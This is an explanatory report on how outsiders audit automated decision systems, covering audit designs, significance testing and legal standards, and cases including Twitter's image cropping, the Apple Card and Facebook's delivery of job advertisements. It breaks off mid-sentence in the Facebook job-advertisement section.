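# How people affected by automated decisions audit them from the outside

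## What an outside audit is and what it can show

An outside audit is a systematic test of an automated decision system by people who do not run it and have no access to its internals. An automated decision system is software that decides, ranks, prices or selects for people, alone or as part of a human process. Examples include the software that picks which job advertisements a Facebook user sees and a program that scores applicants before a recruiter opens any file. Simple software also counts, such as a short checklist that a government office runs by computer to choose which students' grants to investigate.

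Suspicion of such systems goes back a long way. In 1960 American Airlines launched SABRE, a booking computer through which travel agents came to reserve seats on many airlines. As Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount in *Auditing Algorithms*, employees learned that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and the company arranged the display to favour its own flights. Agents and rival airlines could not see the ranking rules, but they could see that the top result was often an American flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. Antitrust investigations followed, and in 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. (American's president had told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system at all.)

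### Who does the testing

People affected by an automated system sometimes audit it themselves. When Priceline let travellers name their own price for a hotel room, regulars on a web forum called BiddingForTravel posted their bids and whether each had succeeded. After pooling these reports, they began to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as advice was false. Sandvig and colleagues treat the forum as an early, informal audit. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) extends the term to ordinary users who expose a product's harmful behaviour.

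More often, researchers, journalists or campaigners run the test, with the affected people or on their behalf. Involving them is useful because people who live with a system often know which cases are worth trying. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which describes a tool for collecting and rating chatbot conversations, cites earlier work in which community members without technical training led investigations of whole systems, with some help forming hypotheses and gathering evidence. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) draws on workshops with educators in Hawai'i, where local context shaped even which outputs the participants found concerning.

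Researchers use the term "external audit" inconsistently. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, call an audit "external" when the company neither cooperates nor opens its data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use the same word for an auditor the company hires. In this report, an outside auditor has no contract with the company and no access to its internal data or systems.

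### From landlords to software

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the method to the American civil-rights movement in the 1940s and 1950s, when civic groups and researchers surveyed race relations in their own communities. Statutes did not yet protect civil rights, so the groups had to rely on persuasion, using the information they gathered about discrimination. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for large in-person audits in which matched Black and white testers posed as home seekers. The results showed discrimination across the country and influenced federal policy.

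Matched testers still differ in a hundred small ways, and a tester who expects a cold reception may help to produce one. Researchers therefore moved towards letters and résumés, where they control every word. In the best-known study the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each, varying the names. White-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks, which is the same as saying that Black-sounding names drew about a third fewer. (Vecchione and colleagues give it as 50% fewer, a much larger gap than the study found.)

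In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues proposed using this method on internet platforms. They noted that the housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no single landlord mattered much. A test of Google's search ranking, however, examines one particular company. They expected platform audits to resemble investigative reporting or a prosecution more than a survey, and to meet organised corporate opposition.

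### The main designs

Sandvig and colleagues listed five audit designs: reading the code, surveying users, scraping, sock puppets and crowdsourcing. Outsiders can seldom read the code. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms and found only one code audit, of news apps whose source was already public. User surveys are cheap and can suggest where to look, but people misremember and distort their answers. Most audits use the other three designs.

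**Scraping** means repeatedly querying a platform, usually by script, and recording the results. The tester controls the queries and can keep going for months. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 micro-genres on Netflix this way. Plain scraping reveals little about personalised results because it doesn't model a particular user. The script also breaks whenever the site changes its layout. Urman and colleagues counted 87 studies that scraped without modelling a user and 48 that modelled one.

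A **sock puppet** is an account that a tester controls and that poses as an ordinary user. The tester sets its stated age, location, clicks and viewing history, and can change one of them while keeping the rest the same. Some testers now let an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses the actions, run the account. The weakness of sock puppets is realism, since an account that is three days old and has no friends may get treatment that no real person gets. The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of methods for regulators, *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), calls sock puppets at best a proxy for individual users.

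**Crowdsourced audits** combine observations from many real users. The organisers keep some control if they tell people what to search for and when. They have almost none if they only record what people happen to see, but those records reflect genuine use. One team used a browser extension to collect prices from 340 shoppers and found stores that charged different people different amounts for the same product. The Markup, a news organisation, paid more than 2,000 Americans to install a browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Panels like this cost a lot to recruit. They also tend to cover desktop computers and miss phones, which is a serious limitation because so much use happens on phones.

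In **data donation**, users hand over their own records from a service so that someone can analyse the combined data. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) classes it as a form of crowdsourcing and gives the example of DataSkop, a donation platform that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch built with partners. Donated records can cover a period before anyone suspected a problem, but they contain only what the service chose to log and release. Donors also decide for themselves whether to take part, and a driver who feels cheated is more likely to send in pay slips.

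Later lists added a design that is important for studying advertising. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, calls it the carrier puppet, and Urman and colleagues call it repurposing. The tester uses the platform's own functions to test it, for example by buying two advertisements and tracking who receives each. All ten repurposing studies in the Urman review examined ad delivery. Because the recipients are real people, the test can affect what it is studying, which scraping hardly does.

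Good audits combine methods. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (2019), a study of Apple News, used volunteers to see how much the app personalised in practice, and used simulated phones to collect data from several devices in the same second. For long-term collection it used a scraper, because the researchers found they could not rely on crowdsourcing for consistent data over time.

### Black-box access and the paired test

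Black-box access lets an auditor give a system inputs and observe its outputs, and nothing more. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting the components. They rate it above access to the training data or training procedure, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, while outputs are evidence about the particular system being audited. They conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access.

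Cen and Alur imagine an auditor who can submit any input at will. Outsiders often have less access than that. Someone testing an employer's hiring software has to use whatever form the employer provides, and gets one answer per application, weeks later. A volunteer on a recording panel does not choose inputs at all.

Testers can make causal claims because they choose the inputs. A paired test compares two cases that are alike except for the one feature under test. Suppose a tester writes one résumé, tosses a coin for each employer, and sends it under a man's name on heads and a woman's name on tails. Employers vary in size, mood and prejudice, but the coin toss spreads that variation evenly over both names, apart from chance. If the replies differ by more than chance would produce, the name caused the difference. The same logic applies when each employer gets both versions, and the comparison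 is more precise.

An audit that compares ordinary users does not assign them to groups at random. Women and men on a platform also differ in age, browsing history, friends and hours online, and any of these may affect what they see. Analysts can adjust only for the differences they have measured. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a scraping study of gig-work sites that compared workers' race with their place in search results, but the researchers could not obtain workers' locations. Clients may reasonably prefer someone nearby, and in a segregated city distance is correlated with race, so a racial gap in ranking could have come from distance. The Markup warned for similar reasons that its panel's results did not prove that Facebook aimed particular content at particular groups.

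Comparing paired accounts can also mislead. A name hints at class and age as well as race, so a test meant to isolate race may also pick up the effects of the other two. Platforms also change their results from minute to minute for reasons unrelated to the user. A careful tester runs both accounts at the same time and adds a pair of identical accounts to see how much their results differ.

### What outputs rarely reveal

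Cen and Alur note that black-box tests cannot reveal intent. The same output can come from malice, carelessness or an honest attempt to maximise clicks. This is a serious limitation because intent is a factor in assigning blame under much US law.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, observe that output-based methods can establish that a system behaves in a certain way but not why. Published code does not always fill that gap. They traced the timeline back towards its sources through the recommendation code that X has released, some 615,000 lines, and hit 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. So an outsider who cannot read the code is missing less than one might think, at least when the alternative is a partial release.

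An audit covers only the accounts, places and weeks in its sample, so its results may not reflect the system's effect on the whole population. Of the 176 studies in the Urman review, 100 included data from the United States and 132 dealt with English. Findings may also no longer hold once the operator updates or reconfigures the system, as *Data Patching* (2026) notes.

An outside test may not show whether or how a system was used in a given decision. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face-recognition product, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon objected that the group had set the confidence threshold at 80%, when the company recommended 99% for police work. The group replied that 80% was the default. Both statements can be true, but neither shows what threshold any police force was using on the day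 of an arrest. A person may also overrule the software, or make the decision at a stage the test didn't cover. Vecchione and colleagues call this the "thin slice" problem and cite a review of more than 100 audits of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. Substantial further discrimination occurred after employers called applicants back.

### When a gap is more than luck

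Two groups almost never get identical results, even from a perfectly even-handed system. The usual check is the two-proportion test. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of each group that got the outcome, n₁ and n₂ the group sizes, and p the share in both groups together. Then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if the two groups had the same rate, so z expresses the observed gap as a multiple of that typical gap. Researchers conventionally call a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 statistically significant. If the rates were the same, chance would produce a value that extreme about one time in twenty.

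Suppose 55% of one group and 49% of another get an interview, with 1,000 people in each group. The overall share is 52%, the denominator is √(0.52 × 0.48 × 0.002), or about 0.0223, and z is 0.06 / 0.0223, or about 2.7. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. With only 100 people in each group, the same percentages give a denominator of about 0.0707 and a z of about 0.85, and a gap that large would arise by chance roughly four times in ten. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, a tester needs nearly 1,100 people per group. Most groups of aggrieved users can't manage that, which explains a lot about who runs audits.

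The formula assumes that the observations are independent, so fifty advertisements shown to one person can't be counted as if they were shown to fifty people. When each employer receives both résumés, the answers come in pairs, and McNemar's test suits them better. It counts only the employers who treated the two applicants differently. Someone who checks twenty traits at the 5 percent significance level should expect about one false alarm, even if none of them affects the decision.

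A weak result also proves less than companies suggest. A z of 0.85 is compatible with no discrimination and with quite a lot of it. Cen and Alur make this point about New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, whose rules call for enough data to make a bias audit "statistically significant." A test can find a significant difference, they argue, but it can never establish that there is none. They add that if everyone presumes the software is fair until the data show otherwise, the company has a strong incentive to release as little data as possible.

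### Different outcomes, causes and unlawfulness

Reports of audits tend not to separate three claims: that outcomes differ, that a given trait caused the difference, and that the difference is unlawful. Suppose fewer women than men saw a job advertisement. A comparison of ordinary users with a decent sample can support this claim. A paired test can support the claim that the women missed the advertisement because they were women. Showing that the difference is unlawful also requires a legal rule against it, and many differences break no rule. In many places, for example, a shop may charge two customers different prices for the same eggs.

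The most relevant rules concern protected characteristics, traits such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids certain unequal treatment. Direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of such a trait. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The closest US term is disparate impact. The size of a gap matters for disparate impact, so statistical significance alone does not establish it. As a rule of thumb, US hiring guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as suggesting a problem. In the example above, 49 is 89% of 55, so the gap does not meet that threshold for concern, even though it is unlikely to be due to chance with 1,000 people per group.

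Paired tests are suited to detecting direct discrimination but can miss indirect discrimination. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency used a simple rule based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home to choose which grant recipients to check. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how this rule disproportionately affected students with a non-European migration background. Two invented students who differed only in migration background would have received the same risk score, because it was not an input. Auditors with access to data found the pattern by comparing groups of real students, and the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

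How strong an audit's evidence must be depends on when it is judged. In a US lawsuit, the plaintiff sets out the allegations in a complaint and must have standing, the right to bring the claim, which usually requires a concrete injury or a statute that grants the right. The company then typically files a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early, which the judge decides as if the factual allegations were true. At this point, an audit only has to make the accusation plausible. If the case survives, discovery begins, and each side can compel the other to hand over evidence, including code, logs and emails that outsiders could not reach. Outside audits are probably most useful legally in helping cases get to discovery.

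European claimants usually cannot obtain as much evidence from the other side as US discovery allows. EU equality law partly makes up for this with a presumption of discrimination. Once a complainant's facts are enough to suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. A company that cannot or will not explain its own software may then lose on evidence that came entirely from outside.

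At a US trial, the plaintiff has to prove the case, and the company's experts can challenge the audit's sample, pairing and arithmetic. Most civil cases end before trial, by dismissal or settlement, so courts seldom rule on whether an audit's findings were right.

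## Users who compare results: Twitter's image cropping and the Apple Card

Some outside audits have no organiser. A user posts an odd result, others try to reproduce it, and within days thousands of people have joined in. This happened in 2020, when Twitter users complained that the site's photo-cropping software favoured white faces. The company measured the effect, confirmed part of it and withdrew the feature. Ten months earlier, in 2019, Apple Card customers had complained in the same way that the bank behind the card gave women lower credit limits, but the regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination.

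### A crop that anyone could test

In 2018 Twitter introduced new software for cropping photographs to a consistent size in the timeline. The software, trained on recordings of human eye movements, gave each point in a picture a saliency score that predicted how likely people were to look there. It then cropped around the point with the highest score.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a doctoral student, posted a screenshot to show that the video-call service Zoom was failing to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview of the screenshot showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. Madland swapped the two halves and posted the picture again, with the same result. Other users then ran their own tests. In the most famous one, someone put Senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a very long picture and Barack Obama at the other, so that the preview had room for only one of them. McConnell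 appeared whichever end he was on. The tester then swapped the two men's ties, in case the software was responding to McConnell's red one, and McConnell appeared again. *Everyday algorithm auditing* lists further tests that used different backgrounds and contrast levels, cartoon characters and dogs.

These were decent paired tests, and they ruled out position and tie colour. But every version of the McConnell test used the same two faces. Since the software always cropped to the top-scoring point, a face that scored even slightly higher than the other would be chosen every time. Repeating the test with that pair of photographs therefore couldn't show how the software treated white and Black people in general. One user saw the problem and ran 92 trials with pairs from a research collection of faces. That test used a plain white background, and the crop favoured the Black faces, as Yee, Tantipongpipat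 and Mishra (2021) note in *Image Cropping on Twitter*.

### What Twitter measured

Twitter had tested the software before launch. According to its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff joined two faces from different groups into one image, recorded which face scored higher, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias. But even if the software were unbiased, chance alone would spread one group's share of the wins between about 43% and 57% in 95% of such tests. A test of that size would miss a true split of 54 to 46 about four times in five.

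Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, ran the test again with 10,000 random pairs per comparison. They used photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database, and checked whose picture contained the highest-scoring point. An unbiased crop would land on each group half the time. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the crop landed on the white person in 54% of pairings between white and Black people. The share was 57% when both people were women and 52% when both were men. In pairings between women and men, the crop landed on the woman 58% of the time.

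The users were right about race, although their best-known demonstration compared two men, and the company found the smallest racial gap among men. Users had also posted examples in which the crop picked men over women, but on average it favored women, and this gap was wider than the racial one.

The company's figures have a margin of error of about one point, but that covers only the chance involved in drawing pairs from this collection. The smallest of the four groups contained 213 photographs, so each one appeared in dozens of comparisons. A different set of celebrities might well give a different split, particularly for a gap as small as the one between men.

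The background seems to matter a good deal. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph before joining it to another, the advantage of white women shrank and Black men were favored over white men. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. This would also explain why the user's test on a white background gave the opposite result. The researchers call this explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the disparity.

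A second complaint was that the software cropped women's pictures to their bodies. Yee and colleagues examined 100 tall photographs of each sex and found at most three per group in which the crop missed the head, usually because it had landed on something like a jersey number. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane tested full-body pictures of women in front of logo-covered backdrops and found such crops at "worryingly high prevalence rates." Both results can be right if lettering attracts the crop, because a red-carpet photograph with a sponsor's name at waist height is then about the worst case, and a general sample of celebrity portraits will contain few such photographs.

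Twitter promised in October 2020 to rely less on automatic cropping. In March 2021 it began showing standard-sized photographs in full to a small group of users, and in May it extended this to everyone. It did not try to equalise the percentages. Yee and colleagues argue that even a crop with perfect parity would take a decision away from the person posting. They also argue that a small difference in scores becomes a large difference in exposure when the software always picks the highest score and people share the picture widely. That summer Twitter (2021) opened a one-week "bias bounty", in which outsiders could examine the cropping code and compete to find further harms.

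### A credit limit that nobody could test

Apple launched its credit card in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs, the bank that decided who got one and on what terms. On 7 November David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known programmer, tweeted that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Customer service could not explain the difference and said it was "just the algorithm". Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, said something similar had happened to him and his wife. The bank replied that it did not collect or consider applicants' sex or marital status. Within days it also raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

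The New York State Department of Financial Services announced an investigation two days after the first tweet. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed witnesses and complainants, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints.

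The analysts used regression, which estimates how much of a gap remains between groups after accounting for other differences. In its simplest form, for credit limits, the calculation is

limit = a + b × woman + c₁ × credit score + c₂ × income + …

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. If b is close to zero, women and men with the same scores, incomes and so on get about the same limits, even if the average woman gets less than the average man. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no policy of treating women worse, and no violation of the rules on disparate impact.

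The department also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained. In each case the bank could cite lawful factors such as credit score, debts, income or missed payments. Spouses who shared bank accounts typically had different credit scores. In some couples only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Many complainants believed that shared finances entitled them to equal terms, which the department called a common misconception. The card also had no option to add a spouse as an authorised user, so each spouse had to apply alone.

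The department did criticise the companies' customer service and transparency. US law required the bank to explain refusals but not low limits, and customers initially had to wait six months before appealing. The bank dropped the waiting period after the complaints. It later published an explanation of how it set credit terms and started a programme to help rejected applicants qualify. More than 70,000 people enrolled in the programme.

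The department's finding is much stronger evidence than the tweets because the sample was enormous and the department could see the credit records. However, its report does not include a regression table or a full list of the characteristics the analysts held constant, and it does not explain how they identified applicants' sex, which the bank said it did not collect. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) quote Liz O'Sullivan, a technology writer who had not seen the data either. She thought the method fell far short of what algorithm auditors now expect and had "no doubt" that the software discriminated.

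A more basic limitation is that holding credit history constant removes any disadvantage that works through it. If wives more often have thin credit files because the mortgage is in the husband's name, they will get lower limits, and b will still be zero. The department acknowledged that credit scores reflect a long history of discrimination by race and sex, but noted that lenders may lawfully use them. It concluded that the bank broke no fair-lending law, which leaves open whether women as a group got less credit.

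### Why only one test was repeatable

Anyone with a Twitter account, including people who doubted Madland, could check the cropping claim in a minute by posting a picture of their own. The photograph was the only input, testers could change one part of it at a time, and everyone could see the result.

Applicants can't test a credit decision the way Twitter users tested image cropping. The most important input is the applicant's credit file, which the applicant can't edit and other people can't see. Each person gets one answer. A woman can't reapply as a man with the same history, and inventing an applicant would mean lying to a bank, which is a crime. Comparing a married couple doesn't solve the problem, because spouses share a home and a tax return but differ in the records that lenders use most.

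Thousands of couples could have applied and compared offers without lowering their credit scores, because the bank waited until an applicant had accepted an offer to run the formal credit check that can lower a score. But to interpret the comparison, they would also have had to share their debts, incomes and payment histories. Unlike Twitter users, the regulator could demand those records from the bank.

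### From noticing to remedy

In *Everyday algorithm auditing*, Shen and colleagues list both cases among 15 in which users investigated software. They divide these audits into four phases. In *initiation*, someone notices a problem, usually by accident during normal use. In *awareness raising*, other people learn of it. In *hypothesising and testing*, users propose explanations and try them out, often together. *Remediation* is whatever change follows, such as press coverage, a lawsuit or a new design. Audits can skip phases, repeat them or stop early. The cropping audit went through all four. The Apple Card audit went almost directly from awareness to remediation, because users could add their own testimonies but couldn't run tests.

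A problem's seriousness does not determine whether other users take it up. In January 2019, a user pointed out that Twitter had cropped out the heads of two women in a picture of four AI researchers but kept the men's. Hardly anyone joined in. The same software on the same site drew thousands of people the following year, and Shen and colleagues leave open why.

Proof doesn't guarantee attention either. Hotel guests found that Booking.com displayed a score of 2.5 out of 10 when they gave the lowest mark in every category. Anyone could confirm this, but it got little publicity, perhaps because guests had no way to talk to each other on the site. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1. Small businesses that suspected Yelp of hiding their good reviews when they refused to buy advertising got far more attention. Nearly 700 lawsuits followed, but none succeeded, and the businesses never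 proved the bias.

Li and colleagues analysed 17,984 tweets from four user audits, including 11,323 about the cropping and 2,408 about the Apple Card, to see how participants divided the work. The vast majority of participants tweeted once. Activity on the cropping peaked three days after the first post. Some tweets offered a hypothesis or evidence, while others passed the story on, put it in context or expressed anger. Li and colleagues conclude that spreading the story and expressing anger seem especially important for getting companies and governments to respond. That may be right, and the Apple Card case fits it well, but they chose prominent cases, so the sample leaves out angry threads that got no response.

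### What self-selected reports can support

A single report is sometimes enough to show that a system is at fault. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", nobody needed to know how often it happened or whether white people got the same label, because the software should never do it. Shen and colleagues call this an instance-based audit. Their other category, the comparison-based audit, covers claims that a system treats one group worse than another. For these claims, even many individual examples can be badly misleading.

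Suppose that 10,000 couples apply for a card. The wife gets a far lower limit than her husband in 2,000 couples, and the husband gets a far lower limit than his wife in another 2,000, so the system favours neither sex. Then a famous man complains about his wife's limit. If 5% of the couples with a low-limit wife post their own story, and 1% of those with a low-limit husband do, readers will see 100 stories about wives with low limits and 20 about husbands. More posts would not correct the ratio. The significance test in the previous section can't correct for this either, because it accounts for chance but not for who decides to post.

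Self-selection also affects whose problems get reported. The Apple Card complainants generally had good access to credit, and almost all of them complained because past experience had led them to expect better terms. People whom banks routinely turn down had less reason to be surprised, and they probably have the most to lose from a biased lender.

Such reports can give someone else a reason to investigate. The Apple Card tweets led to an analysis of 400,000 applications, and the cropping tweets revealed that Twitter's own test had been too small. Outsiders can also reduce the bias in such reports by organising. Shoppers filled the same Instacart basket at the same time, and Uber drivers pooled their pay records.

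### Tools for people who don't write code

Researchers have tried to give ordinary users better auditing tools than a search box and a screenshot. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a web tool that lets a person audit Perspective API, software that publishers use to flag toxic comments. To find where the software goes wrong across a large collection, a user would normally have to rate thousands of comments by hand, but with IndieLabel they rate about 20.

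Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains the procedure. The user rates the 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and nontoxic, where opinions are most informative. The tool then uses collaborative filtering, a technique also common in film recommendations, to predict how the user would rate the rest of the test set. Its predictions rely on the toxicity software's own training data, which records many people's individual ratings of comments.

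Suppose a user rates a reclaimed slur as harmless and a politely worded insult as very toxic. Some of the original raters will have shown the same pattern. If those raters gave another comment an average of 4 and everyone else gave it 2, the tool will predict a rating close to 4 for this user. Training takes about 30 seconds. The user then picks a topic or types in some words, and sees a chart of the comments that Perspective API scores differently from the predicted ratings. After checking individual examples, the user selects some and writes a report for the developers. Auditing several topics takes about half an hour.

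Lam and colleagues tried this with 17 people without technical training. The participants found problems that expert audits had already identified and some that had received little attention, such as the software's failure to flag veiled hate and its tendency to flag reclaimed slurs. They sometimes disagreed. For example, some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others wanted it gone entirely.

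The chart compares the software's output with a prediction of the user's opinion, so some of the disagreements will be errors in the prediction, and the user has to read the examples to identify them. The method also needs a suitable set of individual ratings. Stanford HAI suggests that third parties could host audits without a company's consent, but they would first have to obtain the data. Auditing something like the Apple Card is harder still, because customers' ratings can't reveal what is in other people's credit files.

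WeAudit is designed for software that generates images from text, where there is no fixed test set to rate. It leads users through exploring prompts, inspecting the images, reflecting on what is wrong, reporting it, discussing it and verifying other people's findings. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) summarises WeAudit's field study, which ran for several weeks. Users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and AI practitioners considered the reports actionable and wanted to use them in their regular evaluations. The study tested WeAudit as a whole, so we can't tell from it which of the six activities produced these results.

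### Sharing the work with AI

Park and colleagues, several of whom work at eBay, built on WeAudit's design by adding AI agents to help people audit a shopping chatbot. One agent suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures in the chatbot's answers, and a third drafted the report. The human auditor decided what to test, what counted as a failure and what to submit. A fourth agent combined the finished reports for the company's staff. In the experiment, 71 people audited the chatbot both with and without this help.

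The average share of attacks that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. But the suggestions could also narrow what people tried next, and auditors frequently accepted the agents' verdicts and drafts with little change, which is a problem for a method promoted for its use of human judgement. The four practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what an audit had covered, whether they could reproduce each failure after a fix, and how well the auditing agents themselves worked.

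Trust can make users less critical even without an AI assistant. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held three workshops in which 21 participants audited a search engine for Wikipedia articles. They compared a ranking method that matches keywords with a neural one that takes account of meaning. For the query "famous doctor", the keyword method scored 0.09 on a standard measure of how well the relevant results rise to the top, and the neural method scored a perfect 1. Participants identified several possible harms and asked to see more of how the engine worked. The researchers had also manipulated one of the rankings. As participants came to trust the better method, they examined its results less critically, and manipulation went undetected.

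Users could easily notice when Twitter's crop cut off a head, but a plausible list of search results with something missing gives them no reason to start testing. The workshops show that this can happen, but not how often, because they were small and most participants were students or young professionals.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated finding disparities from judging them. The researchers had a language model use the activities in an American time-use survey to invent everyday decisions, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The model then made each decision while playing 20 characters from each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. They measured disparity as the highest group's rate of choosing an action minus the lowest group's rate. From 804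 pairings of an activity with one of those three traits, they kept 506 cases with a statistically significant gap.

They were looking for bias and allowed up to three further attempts when a scenario showed none, so 506 out of 804 is not an estimate of how common bias is. But chance alone doesn't explain the result, because four attempts at the 5% level would produce false alarms in at most about 19% of pairings, or roughly 150.

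The researchers then asked 500 American adults to compare 306 of the cases two at a time and choose which deserved review more. Across 8,010 choices, participants favoured cases that were relevant to many people, had high stakes or showed every character in a group deciding the same way. The size of the gap mattered less. Many participants treated the gaps as facts about the groups and asked whether they seemed plausible. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren on meeting a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as overly fearful, while another considered it realistic.

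## Job advertisements on Facebook: gender and the burden of proof

A woman who is never shown a Facebook advertisement for a mechanic's job doesn't know that she missed it, whereas Twitter users could see a bad crop. To test how Facebook distributes job advertisements, researchers and campaigners bought some themselves, let Facebook choose who saw them, and checked the results in the statistics that it gives every advertiser. National equality bodies in the Netherlands and France have since ruled against Facebook's owner, Meta, in cases based on such tests.

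### How an advertisement finds its viewers

An online advertiser writes an advertisement, sets a budget and chooses an eligible audience, such as all adults in the Netherlands. The platform then decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. Most budgets pay for only a small fraction of the eligible people, so the platform's decision can matter as much as the advertiser's choices. When the platform's choices, rather than the advertiser's targeting, cause a difference in who sees an advertisement, that difference is called delivery skew.

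Facebook makes these choices by auction. Whenever it has a space to fill on someone's screen, it compares the advertisements whose audience includes that person and shows the one with the highest total value. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

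Facebook's software usually sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget. The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad.

Suppose a garage bids $10 for a click on its job advertisement, and Facebook predicts that each man has a 2% chance of clicking and each woman a 1% chance. The advertisement is then worth 20 cents in an auction for a man's attention and 10 cents in one for a woman's. If a shoe shop's advertisement is worth 15 cents for everybody, and the quality scores are equal, only men see the garage's advertisement. Women would have supplied a third of the clicks if equal numbers of men and women had seen it. In practice, competing bids vary between auctions, so the split is seldom total. But even if nobody tells the software to prefer men, an auction can turn a modest difference in predicted interest into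 a large difference in exposure.

### Buying the same audience twice

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found a way to isolate the second step. They bought several advertisements with the same eligible audience, budget and schedule, and changed only the content. Other factors would then affect all the advertisements equally, such as more men than women being online that afternoon or a cosmetics company outbidding everyone for women. Any difference in who saw them had to come from the content and how Facebook's system handled it.

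The differences were enormous. An advertisement about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was more than 80% men, and one about cosmetics an audience that was more than 90% women. The researchers then advertised jobs. Lumber-industry vacancies reached an audience that was 90% male in the most extreme case, and supermarket cashier vacancies one that was 85% female. (The audiences also differed by race.)

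Facebook apparently classified the pictures in advertisements automatically and used the result from the start to decide who saw them. The researchers tested whether users' reactions could explain the pattern instead, since the software might reasonably have shown the lumber advertisement to more men if men clicked on it in the first hour and women didn't. They made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that a person saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Squares that hid stereotypically male pictures went to a different mix of people from squares that hid stereotypically female ones. Viewers couldn't tell the squares apart, so their reactions can't explain the difference.

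The advertising budget also affected the share of men and women in the audience. When Ali and colleagues ran one advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the audience went from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones. They had expected this because other advertisers seem to pay more to reach women, so a low-budget campaign tends to lose those auctions. A small employer could therefore end up advertising mostly to men because its budget is low.

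The study cost a little over $8,500. It came out in April 2019, just after the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had accused Facebook of housing discrimination and the company had replied that the department had "no evidence" against its delivery system. Ali and colleagues said that their results described their own advertisements and not job advertisements in general. But they had shown that an employer could target a neutral audience and Facebook could still deliver the advertisement to a skewed one.

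### Taking qualifications out of the comparison

Few women work as loggers, so a platform that shows logging jobs mostly to men could reply that it was looking for people with relevant experience. US employment law allows advertisers to prefer people with the qualifications a job really needs. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test that rules out this explanation. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that called for similar skills, at employers with different proportions of men and women.

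| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% across car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewellery shops) |

The workforce figures are rough. The one for Domino's comes from a British pay report, although the advertisements ran in North Carolina. But the test only requires knowing which employer in each pair has the larger share of women. If Facebook selected people by qualification, both advertisements in a pair should have reached about the same share of women. If its software had picked up the existing pattern of who works where, or of who responds to which employer, the advertisement for the employer with the larger share of women should have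 reached a larger share of women.

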